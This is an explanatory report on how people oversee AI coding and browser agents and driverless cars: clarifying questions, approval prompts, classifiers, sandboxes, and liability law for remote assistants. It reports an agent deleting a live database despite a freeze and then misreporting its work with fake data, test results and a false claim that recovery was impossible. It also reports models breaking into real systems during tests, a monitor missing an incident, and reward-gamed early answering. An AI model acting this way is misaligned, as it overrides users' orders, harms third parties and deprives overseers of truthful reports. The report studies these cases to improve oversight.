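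The harness also affected how often agents asked. On the incomplete tasks, agents in the harness NullClaw asked in 27 percent of runs, while those in the other three asked in 9 to 11 percent. The agents received no replies, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the restrictions were missing.

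### Teaching an agent which questions matter

An agent can also waste the user's time with sensible-sounding questions whose answers make no difference. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this with 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers. Each task was missing some facts that would change the best plan and others, similarly worded, that would not.

The four leading models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. They were therefore only slightly better than an agent that asks about missing facts at random. Their first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

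An agent scheduling nurses could work out the schedule for each possible answer before asking whether a nurse prefers mornings, and skip the question if the schedule stays the same. For programming, *CONTRA* (2026) similarly looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves and filters out the rest. With the same language model, it found more of the necessary questions than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands, and had a better overall balance between missing necessary questions and asking needless ones.

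Training can also improve an agent's judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also helped with the other, so the model had learned something more general than a list of typical database questions.

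The wrong reward can train an agent to stop asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which object a user meant, which sometimes took two or three questions. By the end of one training run, the model answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed more, and it still earned a fairly high reward. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to avoid poor incentives by measuring which kinds of missing information affect success in programming tasks and basing the rewards on those measurements.

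### Do simulated users make asking look too useful?

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, because having people answer thousands of questions would be slow and expensive. Simulated users usually have the right answer in front of them and give it when asked. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a supervising agent also checks the simulated client's replies before the coding agent receives them. Real clients forget things, misunderstand the question, or haven't decided what they want.

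Zhou's planning study compared how people and simulated users reply when an agent proposes a wrong plan. In 79 sessions with 19 people, the person's reply left out the fact that would have corrected the plan 43 percent of the time. An ordinary simulated user left it out 7 percent of the time.

This greatly changes when an agent should ask. As a rough illustration, suppose those figures are also the chances that an answer fails to prevent a mistake. If a mistake wastes 60 minutes and a question takes 10, an agent should ask the simulated user when its chance of being wrong is above 18 percent, but should ask the person only when it is above 29 percent. An agent that learned from simulated users would therefore interrupt people too often. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains its models with a simulated user, GPT-4o, which is given the true intention.

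In the largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

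The size of this effect depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared an agent's success rates within each group. When GPT-4o played the customer, the rates differed from those with human customers by about 10 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 8-point difference between separate groups of people. With GPT-5.1, the difference was 17 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their simulated user may have distorted the results less than one would expect, although reporting a software fault is quite different from changing a flight.

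The people in the customer service study received written instructions about what they wanted, which gave them an advantage over real customers. So the study can't show what happens when users haven't made up their minds.

Simulated users can also make asking look less useful than it is. In Trinh et al.'s test, the simulated colleague replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a specific gap. A real colleague asked "Is there anything unusual about this data?" might mention two problems at once, or realize from the question that the agent had misunderstood the whole task.

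The benefit of asking depends heavily on who answers. Deng and colleagues used records of real coding sessions to design four kinds of simulated user. The models' final programs passed 78.5 percent of the tests for new features with users who behaved like software architects, compared with 23 percent with users who couldn't code. In a separate comparison of 11 models, each did better with the architects than when given all the requirements at once, but worse with the other three kinds of user.

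An agent should therefore ask questions the user is likely to be able to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug couldn't have known, while the Claude models asked what the program did wrong. Someone who can't code won't know which function to change, but can usually say what should happen when a customer presses a button.

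## Who is in charge when people approve, interrupt or take over from software agents?

An agent can ask only about the gaps it notices. For everything else, a person has to step in by editing the agent's plan, approving or refusing single actions, interrupting the work, or taking over the browser or terminal. All four give the person authority over the agent, but that authority often has little effect on what the agent does, because people who approve one command after another miss most of the dangerous ones.

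### Four ways to step in

A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for a plan before the agent changes anything. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the agent then reads files and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits to the code until the user accepts the plan. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor or tell the agent to keep planning. When accepting the plan, the user chooses how to supervise the work. Options include approving each edit and leaving the checking to a second model.

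An approval prompt covers a single action, which the agent executes if the user approves. A refusal is binding because the software blocks the action whatever the model does next.

When a user interrupts an agent to correct it, the stop is a binding order and the correction is advice. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025 to carry out tasks in a web browser, lets the user stop it at any point and change the instructions. OpenAI says it then continues from where it left off, using the new information. The stop takes effect whatever the agent is doing, but the agent may misunderstand the correction or fail to apply it.

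The person carries out the actions only in a takeover. When ChatGPT agent reaches a login page, it pauses and prompts the user to take control of its browser. OpenAI says the system captures no screenshots during that time, which helps protect passwords but also leaves a gap in the agent's record. If the user also changes the delivery address, the agent has to find the new address on the page or get it from the user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that reminds users to tell the agent what they changed. The same problem arises when someone changes a file by running a command in a separate terminal, because a coding agent won't detect the change until it rereads the file.

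| Form of input | Who executes | What the person sees | The agent's picture of the task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | Agent | The intended steps, before most results exist | Includes the new plan, though the agent may not follow it |
| Approving an action | Agent | One proposed action, often with little context | Unchanged after a yes; after a no, the agent may not know the reason |
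| Interrupting | Agent, after the pause | The work so far | Keeps earlier progress and adds the correction |
| Takeover | Person | The live page or terminal | Out of date until the agent looks again or the person explains |

OpenAI's newer cloud browser has a secure sign-in flow for passwords. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also tells users to check website addresses and screenshots, and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site, but this advice only helps users who are watching.

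### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who executes | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Mainly the user | User, with help from the agent on request | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Both | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
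| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Agent | Pauses the agent and requests changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Agent | Approves consequential actions and resolves problems the agent can't |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Agent | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can keep a very capable agent at Level 1 by making it wait for instructions, or run a weak one at Level 5 by letting it do a simple job unsupervised.

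The levels suit individual moments in a task better than whole products. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry puts that product at Levels 2 to 4 because the user can take over, and the agent can ask for feedback and sometimes continues if it gets none. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

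But a lower level of autonomy doesn't guarantee lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that can do so once a user clicks to approve. They conclude the two are about equally risky in practice and warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent without human help, then add more help each round until it succeeds often enough. An agent might fail the first round because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it isn't good enough to do the task. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

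### All four forms in one prototype

Magentic-UI lets researchers study these forms of input together. A lead model writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the model assigns each step to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files. The model can also assign a step to the user, but it is instructed to try the agents first.

Developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or place an order, so a separate language model decides whether to ask for approval.

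Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. Working alone, with GPT-4o as its model, the prototype answered 30.3 percent correctly. When they added a simulated user, also GPT-4o, with a human-written plan for solving each question, accuracy rose to 51.9 percent, although the prototype asked for help on only 10 percent of the questions. When the simulated user was a stronger model without the plans, accuracy was 42.6 percent, and the prototype asked for help on 4.3 percent of the questions.

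The simulated user answered very few questions, but it also gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent hadn't produced one. The informed user raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, and the final answers it supplied could account for much of that gain.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium, all at the same time. Participants often edited the plans to reflect their preferences and found this easy. Changes made after work had begun were less reliable. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and didn't adapt.

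Half of the participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted an option besides yes and no, so they could redirect the agent without refusing outright. When they returned to a task, some found it hard to work out what the agent had done, much as a remote operator has to work out what happened before a car stopped.

One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The participant could have corrected the problem but didn't think it was worth the effort, which may have been reasonable for a ticket price. Better screens and more controls therefore wouldn't have helped.

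### What users of a coding agent actually do

The largest body of published data on supervision comes from Anthropic, which also makes the agent that people were supervising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

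Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

More interruptions could mean closer supervision, but they don't have to. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People's reasons for interrupting are also weak evidence about safety. In 32 percent of cases, the user wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't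 say how many.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of its stops. Only 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation.

The longer an agent works, the harder it is to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to follow from start to finish. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long in case something goes wrong.

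Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. In separate data from agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower. Only 0.8 percent of actions in the same data appeared to be irreversible, so a user who had to approve every action would nearly always be reviewing something that could be undone.

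### Does a prompt that people nearly always accept leave them in charge?

Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are fine, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. To tell whether people are reviewing commands, one has to know what they do with dangerous ones.

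Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never have run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

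Suppose that one in every 1,000 commands is dangerous. An ordinary user who sees 10,000 prompts and accepts 97 percent of them will refuse 300. Ten of the 10,000 commands will be dangerous, and if the user catches them as rarely as the testers did, only one or two will be among those refused and the other eight or nine will go ahead.

People may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose. But real users can see hundreds of prompts in a day, and the testers did worse after 50.

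Users reject 39 percent of plans, a far higher rate than for commands, and Anthropic presents this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They probably do, because a plan comes once and is written for a person to read. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because rejecting a plan is often just a way of asking for a change, while rejecting a command usually means that something is wrong with it.

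Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. 62 percent of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

A user who approves nearly every command can still veto any of them. But if that user misses six out of seven dangerous commands, the agent is effectively deciding what happens, and the approval is mostly a formality, however much weight a court might later give it.

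### When a second model does the approving

Anthropic has handed most of these approvals to another model. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option, in which a reviewer agent can answer approval requests in place of the user.

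The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of those actions. Anthropic left the explanations out so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision.

The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

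Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people working on riskier systems may have preferred manual approval.

An attentive person could still add a lot. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. In those misses, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows better than any classifier what the request meant, so it makes sense to save human approval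 for the few dangerous actions where consent is unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

According to Anthropic's guide, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user has asked for them. The user therefore gets fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding, as well as fewer prompts.

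The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence. This is a fair request, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and commissioned the tests. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

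### The code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a program with an agent from the company Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day of the 12-day project, he found the agent had deleted a live company database during what he called a "code and action freeze". *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes the same deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that the agent reportedly also produced fake data and test results.

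Lemkin had clear authority over the project and clearly ordered a freeze. But the freeze existed only as written instructions to the agent. Nobody had removed the agent's ability to change the live database, as a manager could do by taking away an employee's password.

He also depended on the agent to find out how bad the damage was. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that it had told him the database couldn't be restored. The restoration worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

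Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", according to NDTV. The company responded by automatically separating the database an agent uses during development from the live one. This is a much better remedy than a more strongly worded instruction, because an agent that ignores a freeze can then damage only the development data.

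### Instructions and enforced limits

Current coding agents have both kinds of restriction, and users can easily confuse the two. People can give Claude Code standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which it reads at the start of each session. Anthropic describes these instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, the user can set up a hook, a small program that runs before the action and can stop it. Users can also write rules that forbid particular actions, and these apply even when approval prompts are off.

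OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains the same distinction for Codex. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval, while a sandbox determines what its commands can reach. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox. By default, the agent can change files only in its working folder, and its commands have no network access. ChatGPT's agent mode in the Atlas browser also combines the two. Users can write instructions about which sources to prefer or when to ask for approval, but the agent can't download files or install extensions regardless of those instructions.

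A sandbox works even if the model misunderstands the task or a malicious web page misleads it. But it permits any change, good or bad, inside the area it leaves open, so an agent allowed to edit a folder can still ruin the files in it. Codex reduces this risk by making the folder's version history read-only, which helps the user undo bad edits.

A classifier can check whether an action fits the request, but it sometimes makes mistakes. It works best with a sandbox, which rules out the worst outcomes and leaves the classifier to check the remaining actions. Sandboxes can also make approval more useful. If the agent can work freely inside its folder and needs approval only to act outside it, the user sees fewer prompts, and each one concerns something unusual.

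### A simulation that was connected to the internet

An enforced limit on an agent protects people only if it is actually in place. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

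Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic now thinks the models discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that let them justify continuing the task, and were reckless about possible harm.

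To test this, Anthropic re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself when it realised it had reached real systems, but continued in most re-runs. A third recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

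The Replit agent disobeyed a clear instruction. The Claude models had been told something false about their situation, and they kept believing it, or used it as an excuse, when their own observations contradicted it. An agent that gave more weight to what people told it might have obeyed Lemkin's freeze, but it would have been even more likely to accept that the internet was a simulation. As with a car, an agent should probably treat an order not to act as binding, but it needs to check any assurance that an action is harmless.

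Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that its auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents it had studied in depth. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The testers could have found the isolation fault with much less effort by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment before they started the model.

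## Who answers for the harm when a human's advice was wrong?

When a machine does harm because a person told it something false, the blame could fall on that person or on the company that built the machine to act on what it was told. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars sensibly make the company answer to the state, but they do little to reveal when a human mistake was involved. German law is better at revealing such mistakes because it requires a record of what people outside the car told it. Much less law is specific to software agents, and their users can bear losses they could hardly have prevented.

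### One school bus in three versions

Suppose a driverless robotaxi passes a school bus on a two-lane street in California while the bus's red lights are flashing. In the first version, the software fails to detect the lights, and no remote worker is involved. In the second, the car stops and sends a query to a remote worker, who wrongly answers that the bus has no active signals, as one did in Austin. In the third, a remote worker is steering the car and drives past the bus.

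California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to have a single category for remote workers, the "remote operator", who might or might not be able to drive the car under its earlier rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The DMV split the role in April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* defines the two new roles largely as SAE International does. A remote assistant advises the car, and a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. An assistant may also alert the car to the need for a safe stop. The car is in autonomous mode when its automated driving system is performing the dynamic driving task. A driver is a natural person who drives the car, or is in actual physical control of it, when it is not in autonomous mode.

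The car is in autonomous mode in the first two versions because the software does the driving, even though in the second the car was waiting correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. In the third version the remote worker is driving, so the car is presumably not in autonomous mode. But it isn't in "conventional mode" either, because the DMV defines that as having a driver in the driver's seat. The rules don't name a mode for a car driven remotely.

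Remote drivers must meet stricter requirements than remote assistants. A remote driver needs a personal permit from the DMV and must have held a driving licence for three years. Applicants can have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt someone, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. An assistant needs only a valid licence and training and certification for each type of request. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can qualify.

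The DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too, but dropped the plan after objections. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that assistants give guidance while the car "retains continuous control of the driving function", and that permits would be a burden because staff come and go. The first reason is correct that the car does the driving, but it overlooks the assistant's decision, which was what mattered in the school bus case. Still, a clean driving record would do little to prevent a wrong answer on a screen, and training people for each type of question is probably a better safeguard.

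| | Car alone | Car after wrong advice | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the driving task | Software | Software | Remote driver, wholly or partly |
| Autonomous mode? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| What the remote worker needs | No worker involved | Licence and training for that request | Permit, good driving record and training |
| Can police send the company a notice? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

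### What a police notice can do

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. A California officer who observes a violation can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. This procedure started on 1 July 2026, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), not on 1 January as the committee's paper states.

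The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The notices carry no set penalty, though news reports have called them citations. Under the 2024 state law that created them, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute the notice.

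The DMV then investigates. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). Since April, the DMV has also been able to order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a person in the car. For a company with thousands of robotaxis, the threat of losing part of its fleet should matter far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. But the threat will matter only if the DMV is willing to carry it out, and the committee counts just two earlier actions against manufacturers.

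In the first version of the school bus case, this procedure works as intended. In the second, the notice reaches the right company but may not reveal the cause. The notice has to identify the car, the violation, and the date, time and place, and confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. The officer doesn't have to find out whether a person advised the car, and would struggle to tell from the roadside. The DMV can demand more information, but someone has to think to ask for the remote exchange.

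An assistant's mistake can still count against the company. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a companion document with the same title that covers cars in commercial service, allows the DMV to refuse a permit if an act or omission by an employee or contractor makes the cars an unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so it is hard to predict how many wrong answers would justify refusing a permit.

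The third version is the least clear. A remote driver fits the definition of a driver, so police could in principle give that person an ordinary ticket, but they would first have to find out who was driving and from where. A notice to the company seems unavailable if the autonomous technology was not engaged. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five of its known crashes under remote drivers, so a company might argue that the technology was engaged, which would make a notice possible. It would be better for the DMV to say that police can issue a notice for any driverless car, whoever was steering.

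Police will also miss most violations. The bus cameras in Austin recorded cars that no officer saw. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked the DMV to make sure it also received citations from automated enforcement systems, but the final rules on notices mention only violations that an officer observes.

The notice doesn't compensate anyone. If the car had hit a child, the family would have to rely mainly on ordinary injury law. In the second version, they could argue that the assistant was careless, and an employer normally pays for its employees' carelessness at work. They could also argue that the software was defective because it acted on the assistant's answer. The company would probably pay under either claim, though using contractors could complicate the carelessness claim. The family might have a harder case in the first version, because proving a defect in driving software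 takes expensive experts, while almost anyone can understand a wrong answer about flashing lights.

### Successful advice goes unreported

California also requires companies to report "immobilizations", but only if a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A stop doesn't count if the car moves on after an assistant answers it, even if it blocked the lane for ten minutes while it waited.

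The reporting form makes this a little less certain, because one of its options for how a car left the lane is "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". That option may be meant for tools like the one Waymo built to move cars onto the shoulder. But under the definition itself, a car that continues its trip after ordinary advice isn't immobilized.

The company must also report on the form what it tried before a person moved the car, including remote assistance. The DMV will therefore learn about advice only when it failed to free a car. That is reasonable if the only concern is blocked roads, but it is a poor way to find dangerous advice, because the wrong answer in Austin did get the car moving. The reports would also have been a good way to find out how often the companies' staff help, which the companies have refused to publish.

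Companies have to tell the DMV what triggers a request for help, what the assistant sees, the average and maximum delay, and how they decide how many assistants to have available. Those descriptions might have exposed the weaknesses behind the San Francisco blackout, but they can't show how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

### Europe gives the adviser a legal role

A red light is a better example than a school bus for comparing European rules. A car that drives through a red light on a remote worker's advice breaks the law everywhere, but German drivers may pass a stopped school bus with its hazard lights on if they slow to walking pace, and Britain has no special rule against passing one.

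EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements that fully automated vehicles must meet to be approved before manufacturers can sell them. It allows for a "remote intervention operator", who can, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes, but may not take over the driving from the automated system. This role is close to that of California's remote assistant. The regulation leaves traffic offences and most questions of compensation to national law.

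Germany has the most developed rules on advice. A car's technical supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the car has supplied enough information to assess it and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone. The supervisor must also switch off the automated system when the car signals that this is necessary. The law does not require the supervisor to watch the car continuously.

If a supervisor wrongly approved driving through a red light and someone was hurt, the victim could claim against the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone was at fault. The keeper, usually the operating company, must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. The victim could also sue the supervisor, but would have to prove that the supervisor was careless.

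A remote driver in Germany is in a weaker legal position than someone who only approves a vehicle's manoeuvres. Since December 2025, a separate regulation has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period and treated the person at the controls as the vehicle's driver. German law presumes that a driver was at fault in a crash unless the driver shows otherwise. Two people in the same operations centre could therefore face different burdens of proof, depending on whether they approved a manoeuvre or steered the vehicle themselves. Presuming fault seems fair when the remote driver made a steering mistake, but less so when the connection failed or the video was late.

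Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company that gets a self-driving car authorised responsible for how the car drives. If no one in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also arrange for someone to detect and respond to problems. Regulators can fine either company if the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and their managers can be prosecuted.

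Victims can claim compensation separately under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a self-driving car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the software or a remote adviser made the mistake. Much of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 was not yet in force in 2025, when the government planned to start pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

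The 2024 Act did not create the licence for remote driving that the Law Commission had recommended a year earlier. The commission wanted remote drivers to remain liable for their own bad driving but not for things they couldn't control, such as a lost connection. The company would answer for those, and victims would receive compensation without proving fault. The commission also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because British courts would struggle to enforce the law against someone in another country. Its division of liability is better than Germany's presumption of fault, since the company chooses the network and the equipment.

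American federal regulators oversee vehicle safety, while states mostly decide who counts as a driver and who is liable. No federal standard sets qualifications for robotaxi companies' remote staff. Who is liable for harm caused by a remote worker's wrong advice can therefore differ by state. At the time of the Austin incident, Texas traffic law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, so police could already ticket the company.

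### The responsibility gap

These laws mostly settle who pays or who loses a permit. Philosophers have asked whether anyone deserves blame as well. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody does:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control.
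3. So for some of what such a machine does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

The first step is too strict. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose is to blame if it bites someone, even though he couldn't have predicted whom or when. A company that puts learning software on the road likewise knows the software will make some mistakes, and can be blamed for taking too large a risk or checking too little. Some of the gap remains, because a company might do everything reasonable and still cause a death. Laws like Britain's can compensate the family in such a case, but there is still nobody who deserves punishment, which John Danaher called the "retribution gap" in 2016.

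The same reasoning about the company applies when a person's advice was wrong, although the person's identifiable mistake seems to make this case easier. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions in a shift and gets 2 percent of them wrong. The company can expect about two wrong answers per shift, even though the assistant can't know which two they will be. It can therefore decide which wrong answers the car should be able to survive. If the company lets a single answer send a car past a school bus, it shares the blame even if the assistant was careless.

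### The moral crumple zone

When a human's advice was wrong, it is tempting to blame the nearest person for all the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents in which people had limited control over an automated system but took most of the blame. Her examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

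A remote assistant could easily end up in this position. The assistant sees a few seconds of video and doesn't control how the company words the question or how much weight the software gives the answer. The company also has a reason to prefer blaming the assistant, because a software fault may affect every car and lead to a recall, while a human mistake may seem to need only retraining.

But someone with limited control can still be at fault. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers.

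Elish's idea explains why the criminal case accounted for only part of what happened. It does not show that Vasquez was blameless, since watching the road was her job and she could have done it. An assistant would be in a similar position if they answered without looking at the video, but not if they looked carefully and were misled by glare.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard with two conditions, neither of which depends on who operates the machine. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

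The standard suits advice because a person can meet it without touching the controls. A car that detects a school bus and waits for children is tracking a good human reason. The car in Austin did this until it received the answer, then passed the extended stop arms and so no longer responded to the fact that mattered most.

Tracing is harder because the agent in Michigan may not have known what the car would do with a "No", or whether it would check the answer. The engineers who designed the question probably knew, or could have found out. The decision to rely on a single answer therefore traces to the engineers, and the mistake about the bus traces to the agent.

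The standard is vague about how much tracking is enough, and about whose reasons the system should follow when passengers, police and the company want different things, so a court couldn't simply apply it. It works better as a test during design, when a company can ask who will understand each decision and change the system if nobody will.

### Pilots and captains

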